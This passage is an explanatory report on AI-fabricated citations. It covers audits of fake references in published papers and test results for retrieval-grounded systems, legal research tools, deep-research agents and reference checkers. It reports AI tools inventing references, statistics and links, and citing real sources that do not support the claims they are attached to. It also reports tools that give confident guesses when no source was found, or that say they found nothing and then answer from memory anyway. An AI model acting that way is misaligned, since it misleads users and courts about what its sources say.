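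The researchers started from PubMed identifiers, the numbers the PubMed database assigns to biomedical papers. For each reference with one, a program fetched the PubMed record for that number and compared it with the reference as printed. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, set aside mismatches that looked like sloppy formatting. The program then searched four databases for the remaining references and counted a reference as fabricated if none listed it.

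The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The reported "12-fold" rise is in a different measure, a rate per 10,000 papers that went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. That rate must count invented references rather than papers, because it was 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, while one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

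Neither unit can be compared with the percentages in the table above, which are shares of all references. The Lancet papers had about 39 checkable references each, so 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central, from a few months earlier, is 0.27%, about twenty times higher for much the same body of literature.

The identifiers probably account for most of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so a reference to it could enter the Lancet audit only if somebody, or some publisher's software, attached another paper's number to it. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no number, saying these were mostly websites, books and the like. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that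 the most blatant fakes are probably in that 23%. The same reader found a materials science paper, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently invented references, including one by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The figure of 4,046 is best read as a minimum.

The system's 91% "accuracy" is really its precision, the share of references it flags as fabricated that really are. The figure is an estimate from three reviewers, who did not always agree, checking 500 entries without seeing the system's answers. At that precision, around 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably mistakes. Across 97 million references, that is a very low false positive rate of about 4 in a million. But the test did not measure the detection rate, and a system that found only one in twenty fabricated references could have the same precision.

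Ella Flemyng, of the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called it "simplistic" because it treats a reference that supports a paper's conclusion the same as an inessential one in the introduction. Both criticisms seem fair, but neither casts much doubt on the rise in fake references. Some cases are plainly serious, such as one paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. Review articles, which doctors use to decide on treatments, had a 57% higher rate of fake references than other papers.

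### Checking by hand

A third, much smaller audit, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), examined the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. A program that used no AI flagged every reference without an exact match, usually 5 to 10 per paper. The researchers then searched for each flagged reference themselves, checking the cited pages of the volume when necessary.

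They found no "mysterious" citations in 2021. In 2025 they found 38, in 13 of 353 papers (3.7%). Some of the 38 only reworded the title of a real paper, so they are errors of detail rather than fabrications as defined here. In the Lancet audit, the rate for the same year was about 0.2% of papers. Computing researchers use AI more than most, so a higher rate is expected, but the size of the difference is another reason to think the Lancet count is low.

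The works cited in these 38 references are not where they should be, but we don't know that AI wrote the references. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, and none of the papers' authors disclosed using it for citations. One paper's authors disclosed using AI only for grammar, but a genuine reference in that paper had a link ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds.

One of the missing papers turned up on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. It was an unfinished text with bulleted lists and empty figures, and someone had uploaded it on the day the paper citing it was due. It looks as though somebody made a source to fit the citation. It would have passed a check that searched the whole web, as would the sentence Feldman attributed to *Mata*.

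### How a correct number becomes a false reference

In September 2025 the journal PNAS published a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain by two researchers at Israeli universities, and retracted it on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了*, an article in the Chinese press, that the researchers asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references could not be found in any public database.

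A PubMed identifier doesn't indicate the paper's title, so a language model that doesn't look the number up can only guess. Copilot evidently skipped the lookup or didn't use the result.

The authors presumably chose real papers, since they had the PubMed numbers. The fake references came in during formatting, the last and most tedious step, where people are least likely to look for them. Anthropic's expert in the *Concord* case had the same problem with a reference that Claude had formatted. A researcher can therefore honestly say they read every source and still publish a list of papers that don't exist. Comparing each finished reference with PubMed's record for the original number would have caught the problem, provided someone had kept the numbers.

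Retractions like this are rare. When the Lancet audit ended, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers it identified, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Topaz thinks a correction is enough when a paper has only one or two incidental fake references, as 91% of the affected papers do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, would retract all the affected papers.

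### Reports

Nobody has a comparable count for reports by governments, consultancies and international bodies, only individual cases. The Australian government reissued a report in September 2025 to correct its citations and its summary of a court case. Willison (2025) reproduces a note from the new version stating that the findings were unaffected. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity. Hale (2026) describes AI hallucinations in a KPMG report about AI.

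Zhao and colleagues suspect that invented references are a worse problem in reports than in papers, because reports aren't peer reviewed and no catalogue lists everything they might cite. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Their method would work poorly on reports, since a reference to an internal memo or a dead web page fails to match whether or not it is real.

### Is the problem passing?

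Models have improved a great deal since these papers came out. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (November 2026) re-tested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. In a commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the best current models as "at or approaching zero" for invented citations.

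Queen and Zou class the finding as "expired", as they do 44% of the 50 findings. This means that, on the trend line across models, no more than a fifth of the original effect is left. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, originally 55%, the finding could be classed as expired with up to 11% of citations still fake. They also say that some models still invent references.

A study from March 2026 looks much worse. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (a different Zhao), gave four models 144 research questions under five sets of instructions, with no access to search, and looked up the 17,443 references that came back. The best result for any model under any instructions was 47.5% confirmed as real. Asking for recent papers did the most damage of any single instruction:

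| Model | Confirmed real, no date limit | Confirmed real, recent years only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% |

Nearly every reference the models gave had a date in the requested range, but few were real papers, presumably because recent papers have had little time to appear in the training text. Researchers often ask for recent papers, so this failure can arise in ordinary use.

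The program could neither confirm nor rule out between 36% and 61% of the references. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they could not settle the other 15.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the Llama and Qwen models are small enough to run on a good home computer. Newer models may well have a milder form of the same weakness with recent papers, and giving them the date-limited prompts would test this. The Thai statute test broadly agrees with Queen and Zou, at least for the strongest models. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent an entire reference, although it still got authors and identifiers wrong.

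So a researcher who uses one of the best models, with search on, should now see few wholly invented references, but journals may still see many. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of fake references in print rose even as the models improved, because far more people were using them. Many authors still use a free or older model, or one without search, and the Thai test showed how badly a small model can still do.

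Publication is also slow. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. A third of the papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Researchers were mostly studying these models rather than writing with them, but the publication delay is the same. The latest papers in the Lancet audit are from February 2026, months before the release of the newest models Queen and Zou tested. So neither large audit can show whether fabricated references in papers have begun to decline, as they may have in court filings. Any decline should appear first in preprints, which come out fastest.

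Fake references were still getting into print this year. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) describes a May 2026 editorial by the journal's own editors, who could not explain how the references got there.

Better models also do not remove the fake references already in print. Authors copy references from one another, and Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries for nonexistent publications have multiplied since 2024. A model with search, or a careful student, can now look up an invented paper and find it listed.

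## Making the AI answer from retrieved text, and how often its citations still fail

A person using AI to write with sources can let the model write from memory, or have it answer from documents supplied for the question and cite them. Researchers call the second approach *grounded generation*.

Most systems that answer from retrieved text use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search program picks out documents that look relevant to the question, and the system adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. With retrieval, the program looks up the case first and the model only has to copy the date.

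Copying a date is one of the easiest citation tasks. Most legal and scientific citations require the model to find the right passage in a long document and describe it fairly.

### Three ways to attach a citation

In the simplest design, the model cites while it writes. The system labels each document, say A to E, and instructs the model to follow every claim with a label and a quotation. The model generates both one word at a time, like the rest of its answer, so it can produce a label that no document has or a quotation that isn't in the document. A program can catch an invalid label by comparing it with the list of labels.

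Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues built a stricter version that prevents both errors as part of a system called FullCite, described in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026). A program keeps track of whether the model is writing a claim, a label or a quotation, and during a quotation it allows only words that continue a passage in the cited document. But the model sometimes gets stuck. On one set of questions, FullCite used up all its retries around 40% of the time and returned a standard refusal.

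Another design attaches passages after the answer is written. The model writes its answer, software splits the answer and the documents into sentences, and a search program finds the closest passage for each sentence of the answer. The quotation is always genuine because software copied it, but it may not support the claim. A search for similar text could easily match "The carrier agreed to the new terms" with "the carrier never agreed to the new terms", because they share almost all their words. If the claim is false, the search still returns the closest passage.

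In the third design, the model only points to a passage, and software inserts the text. Willison credits Matt Yeung with an early version called Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the Claude models, describes the steps. After a developer sends in documents and turns the feature on, software splits the text into sentences. The model writes its answer with pointers to the sentences it cites, and software converts each pointer into the quoted text and its position. In Anthropic's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer "green" comes with the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20.

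An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation guaranteed that the citation feature's pointers would be valid. In its sample code for developers, Anthropic says the feature will not cite a document or location that the developer didn't supply. But the model still chooses which sentence to cite, and that sentence may not support the claim. A claim may also have no citation. Anthropic advises developers who ask for particular facts from a document to check that each one came with a citation, because the feature does not guarantee it.

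| Design | Fabricated citation | Invented quotation | Distorted citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing, by instruction alone | Possible, but easy to catch against the list of documents | Possible | Possible |
| Cite while writing, with restricted wording | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Write first, attach passages afterwards | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Point to a passage, software inserts it | Ruled out | Ruled out in the inserted text | Possible |

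Answering from supplied documents rules out fabricated sources only if those documents are genuine, and even the best legal databases have included a fake case. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached one of ChatGPT's fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his own opinion. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases. Within a few days, they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. A tool that retrieved text from either database during those days could have quoted a nonexistent case word for word.

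The guarantee also doesn't cover the text the model writes around the inserted quotations, where the model can still name a case from memory with no pointer attached.

### Citation precision and recall

Tests of these systems mostly use two measures. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a source that have citations supporting them. It does not measure whether the AI found every relevant source.

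Suppose an AI writes a memo about freight contracts with five statements that need a source:

| Statement | Citations attached | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence alone is not assent | 2 | 2 |
| A carrier may reject new terms by email | 1 | 1 |
| The shipper must give notice of new terms | 1 | 1 |
| Notice must come 30 days ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Courts read unclear terms against the shipper | 0 | 0 |

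Four of the five citations are good, so precision is 80%. Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 60%. If the AI deleted the bad citation about the 30 days, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%. A developer who reports only precision may have a system that cites very little.

Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. The last statement may be correct law even without a citation, and a false statement counts as supported if its source contains the same error.

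### Deep-research agents in 2026

A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested the three open-source agents that led a public ranking. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. On a larger set of 50 questions, AI-Q had 64.5% recall and 87.6% precision, so most of its citations were good, and the bigger problem was statements without adequate citations.

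The weaker systems made unusual citation errors. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't look up. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the errors began. In these systems, one model searches, another writes notes on what it found, and a main model turns the notes into a report. Extracts copied from a single page rarely had problems (3.8% of AI-Q's did). But 70.8% of the sampled sentences in AI-Q's notes, which combine several pages, had an unsupported statement or a citation problem. The main model introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final report.

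The researchers therefore gave the main model the copied extracts instead of the notes, and precision rose to 94.1% and recall to 69.7%. Telling the model not to use uncited information produced about the same recall and slightly lower precision. The standard errors on these figures are 2 to 4 points, so some of the gain could be due to chance. The judge was also a model, GPT-5 mini, and its sentence-by-sentence error labels matched human labels only 76% of the time. Still, a gain from using extracts is plausible, because a model can lose track of a fact's source each time it paraphrases.

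The 87.6% is much higher than the 39 to 77% that Onweller and colleagues reported for frontier models, but part of the difference probably comes from how the tests were done. Onweller and colleagues fetched each page again, whereas Hirsch and colleagues used the copies that the system had read. Onweller and colleagues also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Many people read such citations that way, but it is harsh on a model that uses them to cite only the last sentence.

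Newer models did not always do better in that test. The share of supported claims fell from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% for its successor, Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 to 47.7% for GPT-5.4. More searching also reduced support for the claims. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 tool uses to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic at every setting. The figures for two tool uses are probably based on few citations, but the decline for Opus 4.6 is fairly steady across all seven settings.

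Many of the unsupported claims may be real facts attributed to the wrong page. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) gave five models search and data tools and asked them 198 questions about cryptocurrency. It then checked whether anything the tools had returned supported each claim, which is a more lenient test than checking the cited source. Only 1 to 5% of claims had no such support. GPT-5.2 was in both studies. In this one, 1.6% of its claims had no support in anything retrieved, compared with 41% that the cited page didn't support in the other. The questions and judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that most unsupported numbers in AI-written papers were real values from the wrong experiment.

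If that is right, searching the retrieved material for the page that does contain the fact could repair a good share of these citations.

Agents also still make up some of the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share at 3 to 13%. This error is easy to prevent because the system logs every page it fetches. Hirsch and colleagues used those logs to discard invented addresses before scoring, and a developer could do the same before the user sees the report.

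### Legal research tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of the big legal databases. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's AI survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%.

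The two tools erred in opposite directions. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often and cited real but irrelevant provisions. When asked whether Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, it answered yes and cited sections on food stamp recovery and child support that don't authorize such deductions. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions it should have found. On a sample of 24 questions, half of its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

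Afane and colleagues scored the answers, so these figures aren't error rates for citations. Fifty-state surveys are also unusually hard, and Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question forced the researchers to cut most of the context. Their own tool, STARA, scored 83%, then 92% after they corrected errors in the answer key that had counted against it. They did not do this in full for the commercial tools. But on three questions where they checked all the apparent false alarms, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 were correct, so a full correction would probably not have raised its score much.

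The correction is a good argument for citing passages. STARA cited the statute behind each positive answer, so the researchers could check all 181 of its apparent false alarms. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed the provision.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reported more favorable results from a July 2025 test of three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on about 200 research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who wrote them. The legal products were 78 to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their cited sources. All four outscored a group of lawyers working without AI.

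However, Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then withheld its results. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

Magesh and colleagues conducted an older study that remains the most careful on citations. They registered 202 questions in advance, tested three products with them between March and May 2024, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as an error if it was factually wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

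| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without sources. Two rows add up to a point or two less than 100% because of rounding. The researchers made some of the questions deliberately tricky, and 22 contained a false premise, so these are not error rates for everyday work. But the tools also made many errors on general research questions.

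These mistakes are to be expected when a tool cites a real source but misreads it. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. It also stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, which struck the law down. An exact quotation from *Byrd* describing that law would pass any quotation check.

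LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents, which pointing to a supplied passage guarantees. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, at least one lawyer took the promise more broadly, quoted it to a court as a reason for relying on Lexis+ AI, and was later fined $3,500. LexisNexis now promises only to reduce hallucinations.

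Both companies have since replaced or extended these products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the 2024 tests cover neither LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) nor Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), so the 17% and 33% shouldn't be quoted as current rates. But the same kind of error seems to persist. The faulty brief in *Farris* was prepared with CoCounsel, and a public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated point.

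### Finding the source of a quotation

Finding the source of an exact excerpt should be easier than the usual task of finding support for a claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test of this by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original among the first three results.

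When the tools couldn't find an article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of saying so. The paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Several tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. All the models tested are now long out of date, but the result is still a useful warning against asking a chatbot where a quotation comes from when an ordinary text search would do.

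Citing a copy of a page can complicate verification, because the copy may omit a later correction and its hash will almost certainly differ from the original's.

### The right document but the wrong passage

A citation to a 60-page opinion isn't much help if the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested how well two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, could cite both the right document and the right passage on three sets of questions with known sources. Each cell below gives the F1 score for documents, then for passages, both out of 100.

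| Method | General questions (ASQA) | Biomedical (BioASQ) | 32 expert fields (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing, by instruction alone | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| The same, with near-quotations repaired | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Cite while writing, with restricted wording | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Write first, attach passages afterwards | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |

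The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the write-first answers came from Gemma. "Repaired" means software replaced a slightly wrong quotation with the most similar passage in the document the model named.

Every passage score in the table is lower than the corresponding document score. The write-first method scored 93.7 on the general questions, which came with fewer than two documents on average, so there was little to choose from. On the biomedical questions, which came with five documents, its score fell by half. The models also tended to cite the earliest documents, with 81.8% of citations on the biomedical questions going to the first two of the five.

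The passage scores somewhat exaggerate the failure because they measure how closely the cited words match a reference passage, so a model would lose points for citing a different sentence that supports the same claim. Larger models would probably do better. Even so, a correct document is weak evidence of a correct passage, and a system that reports only document accuracy may not reveal most of its errors.

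Repair raised Qwen's passage score in all three sets, and it guarantees that the final quotation is genuine. But it could also hide a misquotation that would have been a warning sign of a wrong claim. If the model changed "may" to "must" and based its claim on "must", the claim will still be wrong after the quotation is repaired.

### A supporting passage may not be where the answer came from

A passage can support a claim even if the model didn't base the claim on it. A model may have learned in training that silence is not assent, written that from memory, and then cited *Harlow* because it was among the retrieved documents. The citation would be correct even though the model would have written the same sentence without the document.

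Yeginbergen and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Jonas Wallat and others, *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, which argues that a correct citation isn't necessarily a faithful one. "Faithfulness" here means that the citation reflects what the model used, though other researchers use the word for whether the source supports the claim. With the write-first design, the citation can't reflect what the model used, because software chooses the passage after the model has finished. When the model points to passages itself, the citation may still be unfaithful, because the model can point to a sentence it didn't need.

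The difference becomes harmful when the document contradicts the model's memory. Magesh and colleagues describe how this could happen in law. One state has a special rule, but the model has seen far more text about the general rule, so it states the general rule even when the retrieved case gives the special one. If it still cites that case, it produces a distorted citation.

One way to test whether a model relies on the supplied document is to change a fact in it, such as a date, and ask again. If the answer doesn't change, the model wasn't taking that fact from the document. This matters to a developer choosing between systems, because a system that answers from memory will do worst on recent or unusual material, where people most need the documents. A judge checking a brief can mostly ignore it, because the judge needs to know whether the passage supports the sentence, however the sentence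 was produced.

### When the right source is missing

All these designs work best when the search finds something useful. When it doesn't, the model should say so, but often doesn't. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT would report that it couldn't find a particular law or judgment, then answer from its training data anyway. These answers sometimes received partial marks.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this tendency with 5,314 multiple-choice questions. Each gave a passage from a US court opinion and asked which of five holdings the court had attributed to a case it cited. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six language models still picked a holding in 38 to 86% of those altered questions. These were cheaper models on low reasoning settings, and they had no search tool, so the result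 is only an analogy for a failed search. The most cautious system in the test, a model built to output probabilities instead of text, picked a holding in 30% of the altered questions, but it rejected the right holding in 26% of the questions that had one.

A citation produced this way can pass an existence check and a quotation check because both the case and the quoted words are real. Retrieval therefore reduces fabricated citations the most, and it nearly eliminates invented quotations when software inserts the text. It reduces distorted citations much less, and it prevents stale ones only if the database flags overruled cases and the model uses the flag. Lexis+ AI once presented a California search rule as good law while citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it.

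Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters then in Charlotin's database involved a distorted citation, meaning a real authority cited for something it does not support. That share should grow as lawyers move from plain chatbots to tools with retrieval, and clerks who check only whether each case exists will catch fewer of the bad filings.

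## Checking that the cited source exists

To check that a source exists, a program splits the citation into its parts, searches an index for the work, and compares the result with the citation. A person then checks whatever the program could not match.

### From a reference to a verdict

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, built a checker for scientific references. Simple rules pick out the title, authors, year and any identifiers, and a language model does this if the rules fail. The program searches for the title in Crossref, where publishers register their papers, then in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the reference with the best match and gives a score from 0 to 10. The program labels a reference fabricated if it scores below 1.25, correct if it scores 7.25 or more, and a real work with wrong details if it scores in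 between.

The researchers set those cut-offs using 190 physics references and tested the program on another 792. Its F1 score was 98.3% for wholly invented references but only 81.7% for real papers with wrong details. Averaged over all three labels, the program scored 88.7%, compared with 68.7% for Sonnet judging from memory and 81.2% for Sonnet with ordinary web search. The conditions were favourable because 85% of the original references led to arXiv, which is easy to search.

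The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free index of US cases. The project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that searches 18.1 million citations by volume, reporter and page. A program can send the service about 50 pages of a brief at a time, and the service picks out the citations. In *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, O'Diah (2026) announced in May that AI assistants can call it directly.

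The service reports whether it found each citation. It finds nothing for "1 U.S. 200", and it rejects "33 Umbrella 422" because no series of law reports has that name. "1 H. 150" is ambiguous, since "H." can stand for a series from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and two of those have a case on that page. The service doesn't look up statutes or law journals, so it can't catch an invented section of a statute.

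### A real number attached to the wrong work

A "found" result means only that some case has that number, so the program must also compare the names, as Feldman's *Himmelstein* citation showed. UNC Law Library reports that even the big commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same number.

The same problem arises with DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers and preprint sites assign to papers. Naddaf and Quill describe a case in a 2026 feature for *Nature*. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. A program that checks only whether a DOI works would accept any reference that uses another paper's DOI.

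Comparing names too strictly causes false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial of a commercial checker that uses CourtListener. The checker caught the invented cases that the reviewer had planted, but it also flagged real ones because the brief abbreviated their names, such as "Dep't" for "Department". It flagged other real cases because they had only a Westlaw number, and it gave them the same message as the invented ones.

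### HALLMARK

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured how often checkers make both kinds of mistake. Of the 2,526 references in their benchmark, 1,036 are genuine and 1,490 are bad in one of 14 ways. They made most of the bad ones by altering references to real machine learning papers, but 108 are fakes that turned up in real use.

Some errors are easy to catch, such as a DOI that leads nowhere or a publication date in the future. Others are harder to catch because they change only a word or two of a real title, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". Those two titles differ in 4 of 25 characters, so a program that accepts titles at least 80% alike would accept the altered one. About a quarter of the bad references in the main test set are real works with wrong details, such as the wrong venue or an incomplete author list, which this report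 does not count as fabrications.

The table gives results for those 1,119 references. The last column shows how many false flags to expect in a paper with 50 genuine references.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | False flags per 50 genuine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 47.6% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 90.6% | 15.4% | 7.7 |
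| GPT-5.1, no tools | 83.7% | 41.1% | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 91.1% | 70.2% | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.1 with index lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| bibtex-updater (rules and index lookups) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 2.6 |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 1.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that false positives limit the usefulness of these tools more than missed fakes do, because someone has to check every flag. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches slightly more bad references than Opus 4.7, but it also flags most of the good ones. DOI lookup flags few good references but misses almost four-fifths of the bad ones, since many have no DOI or have one that works.

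The cascade looks much better than the alternatives. Its first stage, bibtex-updater, searches several indexes by title and first author and compares each field of the reference with the best match. This stage settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet cleared only two, and the cascade counted the rest as bad, including 84 that Sonnet could not settle. Flagging all 237 without using Sonnet would have given almost the same result.

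Results are likely to be worse in ordinary use, for two reasons. Kim and colleagues treat the cascade's score as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. They also accepted a reference as genuine only if at least two databases listed its title. A real reading list includes books, reports and theses that may not be in any database, and HALLMARK doesn't measure how often a checker would flag those.

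Detection may also get harder as models improve. Kim and colleagues tested several checkers on references that ChatGPT had generated and Walters and Wilder had collected in 2023. One checker, Sonnet 4.6 without tools, caught 94% of the bad references written by GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer whole papers, and a larger share of its bad references cited real papers with small details changed.

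### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common invented references are. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were invented in August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 39 invented and 9,961 genuine ones.

The cascade would catch 99% of the 39 invented references and wrongly flag 3.7% of the genuine ones, or about 369, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. Opus 4.7 without tools would catch 35 of the invented references and wrongly flag 1,534 genuine ones, so about 2% of its flags would be right.

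These percentages are rough because the 0.39% and HALLMARK's rates cover different errors. Zhao and colleagues counted references whose titles match no known work, while HALLMARK also includes real papers cited with the wrong conference or authors. More of the flags would be useful to someone who wants to catch those errors too. At the 2% rate that Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for a conference, about 35% of the cascade's flags and about 11% of Opus's would be right.

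At the 0.39% rate, about one in every five papers with 50 references would contain an invented reference. The cascade would raise about two false flags in each 50-reference paper. If false flags occur independently, around 85% of papers of that length with flawless references would get at least one. An editor who treated a flag as proof of misconduct would usually accuse innocent authors.

The false positive rate also varies with the references being checked. On a second set of machine learning references, the cascade wrongly flagged 5.8% of the genuine ones, and at that rate about 6% of its flags would be correct. On biomedical papers it wrongly flagged 18.9% of genuine references, or about nine per paper, while Opus alone wrongly flagged 12.5% on the same papers. So the cascade's advantage seems to depend on the references resembling those its first stage was built for.

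The same tools are much more useful to an author who has just asked a chatbot for references. Of the 100 references that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory in Niimi's test, 17 matched no real paper. At that rate, about 85% of the cascade's flags would be right, as would slightly more than half of those from Opus without tools. This is a good reason to run the check before submission, when bad references are more common and a false alarm takes the author a minute to resolve instead of damaging their reputation.

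### Works that an index doesn't list

Search helped every model that Khajavi and colleagues tested, but giving GPT-5.1 access to indexes also raised its false positive rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one index had no record of it, which likely explains the increase, since each index lacks many real papers.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by searching Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every reference and applying different rules to the same results:

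| Flag a reference if | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three indexes lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Most of the three lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

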